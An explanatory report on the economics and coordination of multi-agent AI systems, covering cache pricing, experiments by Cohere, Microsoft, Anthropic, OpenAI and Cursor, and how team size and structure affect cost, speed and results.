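As a model reads, it computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses whenever it refers back to that token. A KV cache stores these numbers so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. Without one, an agent that takes over a task may have to recompute context that another agent has already processed, according to Playtech's *Mai multe plăci video și mai multe tokenuri*, a Romanian article based on VentureBeat's reporting. Val Bercovici of the storage company WEKA says his first rule is never to compute the same token twice. WEKA stands to gain from that rule, but model providers also build it into their prices.

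The keys and values for a token depend on all the text before it, so a provider can reuse them only when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an old one. This suits a single agent, because each of its requests repeats the previous one and adds text at the end. A new worker with its own instructions usually has to build a cache from scratch, though some products now let agents reuse each other's stored context.

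Anthropic currently charges the following amounts, in dollars per million tokens. The price for storing text covers five minutes.

| Model | New input | Storing text in the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
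| Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 2.50 |

With Fable 5.2, rereading a cached token costs one-fortieth as much as reading a new one. The next table applies Fable 5.2's prices to the illustration above, assuming that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added per turn and tools supply the rest.

| Illustration | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 200 turns | $326 | $16 |
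| Four workers, no repetition | $86 | $10 |
| Four workers, 50 repeated turns each | $331 | $24 |

With caching, the single agent costs about $8 for rereading, $4 for storing its history and $4 for output. A perfectly divided team can now save at most $6, down from $240 without caching. At 50 repeated turns, the two designs read the same number of tokens, but the team now costs 50% more than the single agent.

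Caching therefore lowers the amount of repetition that a team can afford. At these prices, an agent that takes m turns costs about 0.0002m² + 0.04m dollars, where the first term is rereading and the second is storage and output. Four workers cost the same as the single agent when

4(0.0002m² + 0.04m) = 16

which gives m ≈ 73. Each worker has 50 turns of its own work, so the team breaks even at about 23 repeated turns instead of 50.

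The discount for cached text has also grown. Anthropic's August price list, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), puts cached tokens at $1.00 per million for Fable 5 and $0.25 for its successor, Fable 5.1. Prices for new input and output are the same for both models. In the illustration, the lower cached price reduces the break-even point from about 40 repeated turns to 23. Cheaper cached reading favours one long context over several short ones, at least for jobs where the workers' reading would overlap.

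A cache expires after five minutes unless the agent uses it again. An orchestrator that waits longer than that for its workers has to pay to store its history again, unless the developer has chosen one-hour storage at twice the price of new input. Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, costs five times as much once a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt is cached. Four Haiku workers taking 50 turns each would stay just within that threshold and cost about $0.20 in total. With 50 repeated turns each, they would exceed it and cost about $2.20.

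Both figures are far below the $16 for one agent using Fable 5.2. If the cheaper model can do the work, the choice of model can affect the bill much more than the choice between one agent and four.

### What teams have cost in practice

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test, and that multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. These figures have different baselines, because the quality gain is relative to a single agent and the token use is relative to a chat, which uses far fewer tokens than an agent does. The test also didn't hold the token budget constant. Anthropic later reported that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent.

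In 2026, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, compared teams of agents with single agents on Vibe Code Bench, a programming test. Playtech reports that the teams used 1.8 to 5.1 times as many resources. They worked faster, but their results were only slightly better.

The most detailed cost figures come from *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere. The paper uses ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 programs that agents have to rebuild from scratch. The agents can run the original program and read its documentation but can't see its code. The score is the share of hidden tests that each rebuilt program passes, averaged over the 200 programs.

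The researchers mainly used GPT-5.6, a family of OpenAI models that includes Sol and Luna. Luna costs about one-twentieth as much per token as Sol. The orchestrator and workers shared a workspace, but each had its own context, and each worker saw only its own assignment. Agents received either minimal instructions or detailed ones to investigate and plan, then write the program, then check it. The orchestrator either waited for its workers or kept working alongside them.

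| Setup | Instructions | Score | Cost for 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Minimal | 52.1 | $48 |
| Team, orchestrator works alongside | Minimal | 55.9 | $182 |
| Team, orchestrator waits | Minimal | 61.8 | $256 |
| One agent | Detailed | 57.7 | $76 |
| Team, orchestrator waits | Detailed | 63.1 | $458 |
| Team, orchestrator works alongside | Detailed | 63.2 | $510 |

All the agents in this table used Sol. The teams scored higher than the single agent but cost roughly four to seven times as much. Most also took longer. With detailed instructions, the single agent averaged 2.5 minutes per task, and the team whose orchestrator waited averaged 9.5.

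Detailed instructions were the best value in the table, raising the single agent's score by 5.6 points for an extra $28. A team with minimal instructions scored 9.7 points higher than the single agent but cost an extra $208, and with detailed instructions the team's lead shrank to 5.4 points. This supports Anthropic's observation that a better prompt can provide much of the improvement that developers expect from a team.

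The single agent succeeded more than half the time, above the 45% threshold that Kim and colleagues proposed, but the teams still did better. Samway and colleagues also found that teams usually gained most on the easier programs, the opposite of what the threshold predicts. These results test the threshold only loosely, because Kim and colleagues counted completed tasks, whereas these scores give credit for partly working programs, and the Cohere teams had much larger budgets. Nobody gave the single agent $510 to spend on more reasoning or repeated attempts, so the experiment can't show that a team was the best use of the money.

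### Paying for workers only where they help

Samway and colleagues next looked for the parts of the job where workers were worth their cost. They measured the points gained per extra dollar:

η = (score of team − score of single agent) / (cost of team − cost of single agent)

When the orchestrator used Sol workers only to investigate and plan, then wrote and checked the program itself, it scored 63.6 and cost $249. A team that used workers at every stage scored 63.2 and cost $510. In the versions where the orchestrator waited, using workers only to investigate and plan added 3.8 points per extra $100, compared with 1.4 for using them at every stage.

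Investigation was the most useful stage because the agents could learn what each program did only by running it. Workers could try different features in parallel without interfering with each other, and the orchestrator could then write the whole program with all their findings in its context. On Commit0-Lite, where agents receive an outline of the code and the tests it has to pass, they had little to discover, and delegating the writing worked best in eight of ten setups. That result is tentative because the benchmark has only 16 tasks, and Sol completes 12 of them perfectly.

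Replacing the Sol investigators with Luna ones lowered the score from 63.6 to 60.5 and the cost from $249 to about $100. The cheaper team kept 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain over a single Sol agent, for 13.9% of the extra cost. Using sixteen Luna investigators raised the score to 61.8 and cost $155, according to @IT, a Japanese technology site that reported Cohere's results. That score is within two points of both all-Sol teams, and the cost is 38% lower than for the team that delegated only investigation and 70% lower than for the one that delegated everything. Samway and colleagues ran the sixteen-worker version only once, though, so small differences in its score don't mean much.

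A Sol orchestrator with cheap Luna programmers scored 56.3, below the 57.7 of Sol alone, and cost more. Using more than four programmers didn't help either. The extra programmers only received smaller pieces of the same plan, and the orchestrator did no more checking at the end. Larger teams of investigators did learn more about the original program, since each investigator ran it about seven times regardless of team size.

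The savings also depend on which model leads the team. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated, and with minimal instructions its teams scored the same as a single agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams cost about twice as much as one agent and scored no higher. In a smaller test of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost.

### Which kinds of integration cost favours

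Cost favours a shared context where agents would need to read the same material, and separate contexts where they wouldn't. The Cohere team that used workers only for investigation combined the two, with workers exploring in separate contexts before a single agent wrote the program in one context. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says most agent teams divide work similarly, with helpers that search but don't write. It explains that every edit involves unstated decisions about style and unusual cases, and that agents writing in parallel make conflicting ones.

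Samway and colleagues also found some evidence in favor of reusing agents that have already built up context. When they raised the limit on workers from five to twenty, orchestrators with detailed instructions started new workers instead of reusing ones that already had context on part of the task. Costs rose by 5% to 17% in seven of the ten setups tested, while scores hardly changed.

The cost argument for direct communication is much weaker. When all the agents could message one another during the work, teams of Sol agents did no better, and teams of Luna agents scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower. Workers sent nearly all their messages to the orchestrator, which would receive their reports anyway.

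When it comes to shared training, cost favors looser integration, because the cheapest teams that performed well combined a strong model with weaker ones. This loosens integration only slightly, since all the models came from one developer. It is also unclear which jobs the weaker models should do. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a system in which strong models plan and cheap ones write the code, the reverse of what worked best for Cohere. In both cases, however, the strong model decides what the cheap ones do, so using cheaper workers goes together with central control.

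### Falling token prices and rising bills

Token prices keep falling, which weakens the case for using one agent to save money. Fable 5.1 cost $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, while its successor costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If all prices fall by the same proportion, the ratio of a team's cost to a single agent's stays the same, but the difference in dollars shrinks. Cohere's most expensive team cost $434 more than one agent for a gain of 5.5 points. At a tenth of the price, the same gain would cost $43, and more customers would probably consider it worthwhile.

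Total bills have nevertheless risen. An agent can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens for a task as a chatbot, according to Business Standard, and companies are giving agents more to do. In a May 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. In another McKinsey survey, a fifth said their organizations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. Neither result is specific to agent teams, but a company over budget has reason to question a design that uses several times as many tokens.

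Lower prices don't always make a task cheaper, either. The price of cached reading fell by 75% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task rose by 18%, from $3.14 to $3.69. Bray (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* that the newer model wrote 140 million output tokens on the same tests, compared with 83 million for the older one. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs a quarter as much per token as Sol, but in Cohere's results, as a single agent with minimal instructions, it cost $1.40 per task and Sol cost $0.24. Haiku used 169 tool calls per task, compared with Sol's 19, and scored 16 points lower.

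For this reason, Bercovici wants companies to measure the cost of each finished task instead of counting tokens. This is difficult even for companies that watch their spending closely. The freelancing platform Upwork tracks what each of its teams spends on models, but Playtech reports that these records don't automatically include the time employees spend correcting the results. An agent team that costs three times as much in tokens could still be cheaper overall if people had less to fix.

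## Why do companies run large agent teams when one agent costs less?

A team of agents can finish sooner than one agent, handle more material than fits in one context window, and try more approaches at once. Each of these advantages can be worth several times what the tokens cost. A company preparing to launch a product may care much more about the launch date than about spending a few hundred dollars on tokens.

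### The price of finishing sooner

Economists have a simple model of how much time a job saves when more people work on it, and how much extra labour that takes. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has applied it to agents, as the newsletter Understanding AI reports. If one agent takes time T to finish a job, then N agents take

T / N^λ

where λ (lambda) measures how well the job divides. Economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter, and it usually lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, ten agents are ten times as fast as one and waste nothing. At λ = 0, extra agents don't help at all. All N agents work for the whole of that time, so their total labour is

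N × T / N^λ = N^(1−λ) × T

A team of N agents therefore works N^λ times as fast as one agent and uses N^(1−λ) times the labour. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running GPT-5.6 Sol, which he says is in line with economists' estimates for teams of people.

| Agents | Speed at λ = 0.5 | Labour at λ = 0.5 | Speed at λ = 0.7 | Labour at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
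| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

To halve the time again at λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many agents and pays twice as much. At λ = 0.7, it needs about 2.7 times as many agents and pays about 35% more.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how many agents are worth running. Suppose one agent would cost c dollars for the whole job, and each hour of waiting costs the company v dollars. The total cost with N agents is

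c × N^(1−λ) + v × T / N^λ

which is lowest when N = (λ / (1−λ)) × (vT / c). At λ = 0.5 the first factor is 1, so the best number of agents is the cost of waiting for one agent divided by that agent's bill. Say the bicycle maker's market report would take one agent ten hours and cost $16, and each hour of delay costs the company $20. The best team then has about 12 agents, which would finish in just under three hours for about $55. One agent is the best choice only if waiting costs no more than the tokens, and ten hours of an employee's time usually costs far more than $16.

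Experiments with large teams fit this picture fairly well. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild each of the five hardest programs in ProgramBench, the benchmark that Cohere used. On one of them, the document converter pandoc, a team of 128 agents passed more than 30% of the tests within half an hour. A team of 32 reached that level within an hour and a team of eight within 90 minutes, while a single agent had not reached it after two hours. The 128-agent team was therefore about three times as fast as the eight-agent team with 16 times as many agents, which implies a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is crude because it rests on one program and half-hourly readings, but it isn't far below Ord's range.

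Anthropic found something similar when it compared teams of different sizes for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, the document it published about the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the biggest improvement came from increasing the team from one agent to ten, and larger teams added much less. The extra agents mostly made the work faster. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

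Teams aren't always faster, as Samway and colleagues found with programs that one agent could rebuild in a few minutes. On a job that short, an orchestrator can easily spend more time briefing workers and waiting for them than it saves. Other jobs have steps that must happen in order. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gives the example of AI research, where people have to wait for one training run to finish before they can learn from it and start the next. He thinks large teams might triple the speed of that research but doesn't expect them to make it 100 times as fast any time soon.

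### Ten thousand agents on one mathematical problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the effort took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages between agents and roughly 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

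OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents used an unreleased model with no public price, but Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that.

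If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used about 100 years of agent time. By Ord's formula, one agent could have done the job in about a year at λ = 0.5, or a little over six years at λ = 0.7. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for teams this large, or whether one agent would have found the proof at all. But OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of the prize problems, so a proof that came a year later would probably have been worth much less to it.

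Brown has said he has no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A team of 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI hasn't checked because running thousands of agents is expensive. He gives most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." An earlier result from the same project supports his view. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems and gave them the Euler result, so the larger team also had a better starting point.

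The agents were less closely connected than one might expect from their 2.7 million messages. They averaged about 270 messages each, or three an hour, and sent one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Some messages may have reached many readers, but most of what the agents wrote was for their own work. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other. It gave the groups different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

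### Working beyond one context window

No model could have held the Navier–Stokes work in its context, because the output alone would fill a million-token window 130,000 times. Even the hypothetical single agent at λ = 0.5, with a hundredth of the labour, would have written enough to fill that window 1,300 times.

Large software projects have the same problem. The original source code of PHP, another of the five programs in the Microsoft experiment, runs to 2.8 million lines, or tens of millions of tokens. Zhan and colleagues argue that a single agent can have only one context window and one stream of actions, and that more agents are needed to get past both limits. Each agent in their system keeps its own context and posts short notes about what it has learned, what has failed and which part of the job it is doing to a database that the others can search. In this report's terms, the agents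 have a lot of shared memory and very little shared context.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, suspects that large teams work well more because each agent has a narrow context than because many agents run at once. Its system gives planning and coding to different agents, which keeps the planner's context from filling up with details and lets each worker use its whole context on one small piece.

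If Cursor is right, long jobs benefit from looser integration of context. They don't require a large team, though, since one agent can carry on from a summary of its own history. Because context is limited, a company would use many contexts over a long job, but it would run thousands at once only to finish sooner or search more widely.

### Searching more widely

Some jobs have no fixed end, and more agents can look in more places. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each of the 45 agents had its own virtual machine, and all of them had the same instructions and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each one which part of the code to search.

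| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 coordinating agents | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The coordinating agents seem to have found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but about half of those flaws were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token when counting only flaws inside those directories. The team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and half of that is still about five flaws per million tokens. It may therefore have kept a modest lead, especially since it spent some of those tokens outside the core directories. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common.

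Something other than the forum may have made the difference. The coordinating agents could choose where to look, and they went wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. They also built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of the same flaws, or they might all have searched the same easy places. Anthropic didn't test this. It predicts that specialization and coordination will eventually beat independent search, but its results so far mainly show the value of a wider search.

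Independent agents risk duplicating one another's work because copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time created a branch of the code with the same name. Agents that can see what the others have chosen can pick something else, but communication doesn't guarantee that they will. When Anthropic asked a team to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program even though they could talk to each other.

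### Do more agents solve harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam argues that large teams of agents work faster than a single agent but can't solve much harder problems. He asks whether millions of AI researchers running in parallel could make AI improve itself ever faster. Some forecasts assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries, and one assumes an even larger effect.

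Naam ranks the possible returns from adding agents in four levels. At the highest level, doubling the number of agents at least doubles the output. The second level is power laws like Ord's, where doubling the output takes four times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5 and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. At the third level, returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same number of points to a score. At the lowest level, each tenfold increase adds fewer points than the last. Naam thinks the best evidence on large teams puts them in the lowest two levels.

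Zhan and colleagues' results for pandoc fit the bottom one. One agent passed 33.9% of the tests after six hours, 128 agents passed 50.9%, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%. Each doubling added about 2.4 points on average up to 128 agents and about 1.4 points after that. Across all five programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average score from 19.3% to 28.8%. These results don't contradict Ord's estimate, because λ measures how quickly a team finishes a job that one agent could also finish, while Naam asks how much better the result gets.

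When agents work independently and a company keeps the best result, there is a mathematical reason to expect such weak returns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, suppose that an agent's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

for large N. The exact values show how slowly this grows. On average, the best of ten attempts is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above it. Each tenfold increase in agents buys less than the one before.

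Communication could change this if agents build on each other's progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, 2026) compared the results of agent teams with the best result from the same number of independent agents. The team members had separate contexts and no leader, but they shared files and a running log of results. Each had to claim a different approach and could switch to another agent's approach only after seeing that it produced a clearly better result.

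The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games without instructions, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one game, LP85, none of 64 solo agents reached the end, while teams of five did so in 65% of 20 attempts. Having five chances to succeed is unlikely to explain the gap. With no successes in 64 tries, a solo agent's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 4.6%, but even then at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time. Giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves didn't help much either, as it did no better than 10% on any level of the game.

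On average across all 25 games, teams of five solved 8.0%, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. The teams used nearly twice as many output tokens, but matching their results would have taken 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

The results are less sweeping than the LP85 figure suggests. Teams of five never finished 21 of the 25 games, and on seven games they made less progress than independent agents. They also trailed until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to share one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse than one agent. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on these games, so LP85 was too hard for a single agent only when that agent ran a fairly weak model. That fits Brown's view that the model matters more than the team.

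In a second test, agents had to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Park and colleagues compared 60 solo agents with 20 teams of three, each given three hours. The best team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best solo agent and 0.894 for the previous record. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own version was too slow to be useful. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough. A third added a bonus for touching the sides of the rectangle. The best solo agent had also tried placing pieces where they touched the most occupied squares, but didn't get as far with the idea.

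Teams of this kind can complete tasks that the same model can't complete alone, so Naam's account is incomplete. But Park and colleagues tested teams of at most five agents, and they expect that returns may diminish with more. Their teams could also use a score to see which ideas worked. On command-line tasks, where feedback is less reliable, two communicating agents did no better than the best of two independent ones. This helps explain why teams did so much worse in most of the equal-budget experiments, where agents usually had no such score and little time to make up for the effort spent coordinating.

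### Small teams and large numbers

Wang and colleagues tested team sizes between five agents and thousands. They gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 automatically scored tasks, including graphics-chip code, formal proofs and an attack on a web browser. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a relatively small model. Team members kept their own contexts and shared a forum, as in the Anthropic experiment.

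In tests by Wang and colleagues, the best of ten separate teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The best team of ten also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they ran such large teams. On those four tasks, a single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64. Earlier research has found that large groups tend to converge on one solution, while separate teams can each settle on a different one. Unlike independent agents, agents in a team can also share discoveries. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, teams of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1.

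Adding a second agent helped more than doubling one agent's time. On the same task, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, at the same cost, scored 5.4 points higher than one. In Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tests, smaller teams caught up with larger ones when they had more time, but the smallest of those teams had ten agents.

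These results favour some shared memory within small teams and independence between teams, but not tighter control. Wang and colleagues also tried teams in which a manager assigned the work, and these generally scored below teams without a manager.

A company that wants speed has a reason to add agents, which it can do without connecting them more closely. Closer ties would increase speed only if they raised λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 would make a team of 10,000 agents 6.3 times as fast and cut its bill by the same factor. Park and colleagues' results suggest that sharing tested ideas can have a similar effect among three to five agents. Evidence is missing for the largest teams, because Zhan and colleagues varied the number of agents, not how closely they worked together, and OpenAI has not repeated the Navier–Stokes run with its agents kept apart.

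## Does working on one product force agents into closer coupling?

Agents that hunt for security flaws or try different routes to a proof can mostly ignore one another, because nobody has to fit their results together. When agents write one program, every piece has to run with the others, and a careless change by one agent can break another's work. This pushes developers to connect agents more closely in some respects, especially by giving them a shared record of design decisions. But developers have also reduced interference by dividing the work so cleanly that most agents need to know very little about each other.

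Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which records every change. Each agent edits its own copy and saves its changes in batches called commits. To add them to the main version, the agent may open a pull request, a proposal that another agent or a person can review and merge. A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines in different ways, and someone then has to pick one version or write a new one.

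### Two attempts to rebuild SQLite

In July 2026, Cursor asked two generations of its agent system to each rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust. Lin reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no internet access and none of the original code or tests. Cursor graded the results on a test suite with millions of database queries and never told the agents that it existed.

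Both systems used planner agents to divide up the job and worker agents to write the code, and Cursor ran each system with four combinations of models. After four hours, the old system passed between 11% and 77% of the tests, depending on the models, and the new one between 73% and 85%. All four runs of the new system later reached 100%.

The difference was clearest between the two runs that used only Grok 4.5. Cursor paused the old one within two hours because its conflicts kept accelerating.

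| Grok 4.5 | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 before the pause | fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system's biggest coordination problem was duplicated design. Two planners with no information about each other's work would build the same thing in different places and ways. Three of the 54 packages, each roughly one major component, dealt with SQL, the database query language. Even when planners had that information, they sometimes changed the same files back and forth. Workers also handled conflicts badly. Resolving one would have required stopping to take in the other agent's context, so they either overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. Popular files kept growing, and 1,173 agents touched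 the worst one.

Conflicts fell by a factor of about 70, but commits fell too. The old run had roughly one conflict per commit. If the new run kept up its early pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so it had at most one conflict for every two commits. The new agents therefore avoided interference largely by doing much less redundant work. Cursor had built its own version control system, which can handle about 1,000 commits per second, but the Grok run averaged one every seven seconds.

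The new system also produced shorter code. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old system's database engine was 64,305 lines long and the new system's was 9,908.

### Cursor's remedies

Cursor had separated planners from workers months before the SQLite comparison. In January, Lin explained in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor first gave all agents the same role and a shared file for claiming tasks. Each agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents often held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. Removing the locks helped, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks and avoided hard ones.

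Cursor then put planners in charge of dividing up the work. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that by February, each worker had its own copy of the repository, talked to no other agents, and sent the planner a single report when it finished. Lin compares these tiers to Ronald Coase's theory of the firm. The split between planners and workers can't by itself explain the improvement in July, because the old system already had it. In the new system, planners must also settle design questions themselves instead of delegating them, and make sure that no question is decided in more than one part of the plan.

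Agents use shared design documents to resolve disagreements between planners. Suppose one planner decides to store dates as text and another decides to store them as numbers. Each records its decision in a document, and code that depends on the decision contains a reference to that document. The compiler checks these references. Another agent reconciles the contradictory documents, and the change reaches the affected code through the references.

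Cursor added a neutral agent that resolves merge conflicts for both sides. This reversed its advice from January, when Lin wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves. Cursor had also removed an agent called the integrator because hundreds of workers had to pass their changes through it. The new agent steps in only when there is a conflict, so it is probably less of a bottleneck.

Workers can also flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones. By contrast, agents hesitated to change core code even when necessary. Cursor now allows an agent to make a focused change outside its assignment if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design no longer compiles, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt.

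The "Field Guide" is a folder in which agents record surprising things that later agents should know. Every agent receives its index at the start, and a limit on its length forces the agents to choose what to keep. Cursor also varied its reviewers. Some saw a worker's full history, others only its output or the codebase, and some ran on different models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything, but different kinds caught problems that others missed.

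| Remedy | More integrated | Less integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Planners and workers | Control, because planners assign the work | Context, because workers see only their own piece |
| Design documents | Memory | None |
| Neutral conflict resolution | Control, because one agent can overrule two others | Context, because workers needn't study each other's work |
| Splitting large files | Control, while the system blocks commits | Memory, because fewer agents write to the same file |
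| Permission to change core code | Memory, through comments in the code | Control, because agents can leave their assignments |
| Field Guide | Memory, and context through the index | None |
| Varied reviewers | Control, because more agents check the work | Context and training |

Working on one product thus led Cursor mostly to tighten control. Cursor also added shared memory but kept shared context low. None of the remedies required joint training, and the agents had a common goal from the start. Cursor didn't test the changes separately, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Lin suspects the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the results.

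### What the SQLite runs cost

The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 for the workers. The Decoder gives the full range of costs.

| Models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planner, Composer 2.5 workers | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 in both roles | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 planner, Composer 2.5 workers | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 on its own | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $10,565 |
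| Fable 5 on its own | $20,057 |

The table doesn't show whether a team costs less than a single agent, because Lin doesn't say whether "on their own" means one agent or one model in every role, and Cursor graded those two runs only informally.

Cheap workers clearly saved money, though. The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus and Composer. The Decoder attributes this gap almost entirely to price, but the GPT-5.5 run also used 14.7 billion tokens, compared with 2.6 billion for the cheaper run, so token use accounts for most of the difference in total cost. Using Fable 5, a more expensive planner, didn't help. Its planning cost slightly less than Opus 4.8's, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

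### Eighty agents and one game

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with much less structure. It asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a repository. Anthropic tried five models and let each team work for 12 hours.

It measured coordination in two ways. The merge fraction is the share of pull requests that the team had merged by the end. Code sharing is the extent to which an agent works on files that others have mostly written. If p is the fraction of a file that the agent wrote, the others wrote 1 − p. Anthropic averages 1 − p over the files, weighting each by p:

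code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that writes all of one file and a fifth of another scores (0 + 0.16) / 1.2 ≈ 0.13, while one that writes a fifth of each of five files scores 0.8. Anthropic reports the median agent's score for each team.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In teams of 80, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, and both left most of them open. The agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share of pull requests that each model merged also fell steeply as the teams grew.

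Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests because they hardly worked together. The median agent wrote nearly everything in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also working on other agents' files. It shared more code than the other models, but every model's code-sharing score was low.

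All the games were poor. They ran at speeds that didn't suit people, had confusing interfaces, and were hard to learn. Anthropic thinks models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. So although the experiment shows that newer models interfere with each other less, it doesn't show that sharing code produces a better product than dividing it.

Anthropic told some teams of agents which groups to form. In other teams, it named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. Neither approach did much better than asking the agents to form teams. This may be because the instructions only described a hierarchy, whereas Cursor's system enforces one by preventing planners from writing code and workers from planning.

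### Sharing code or dividing it

Anthropic treats agents that keep to their own files as a failure of coordination, while Cursor deliberately builds its system that way. Which company is right depends on how often the parts of a product affect each other and what agents can do when that happens.

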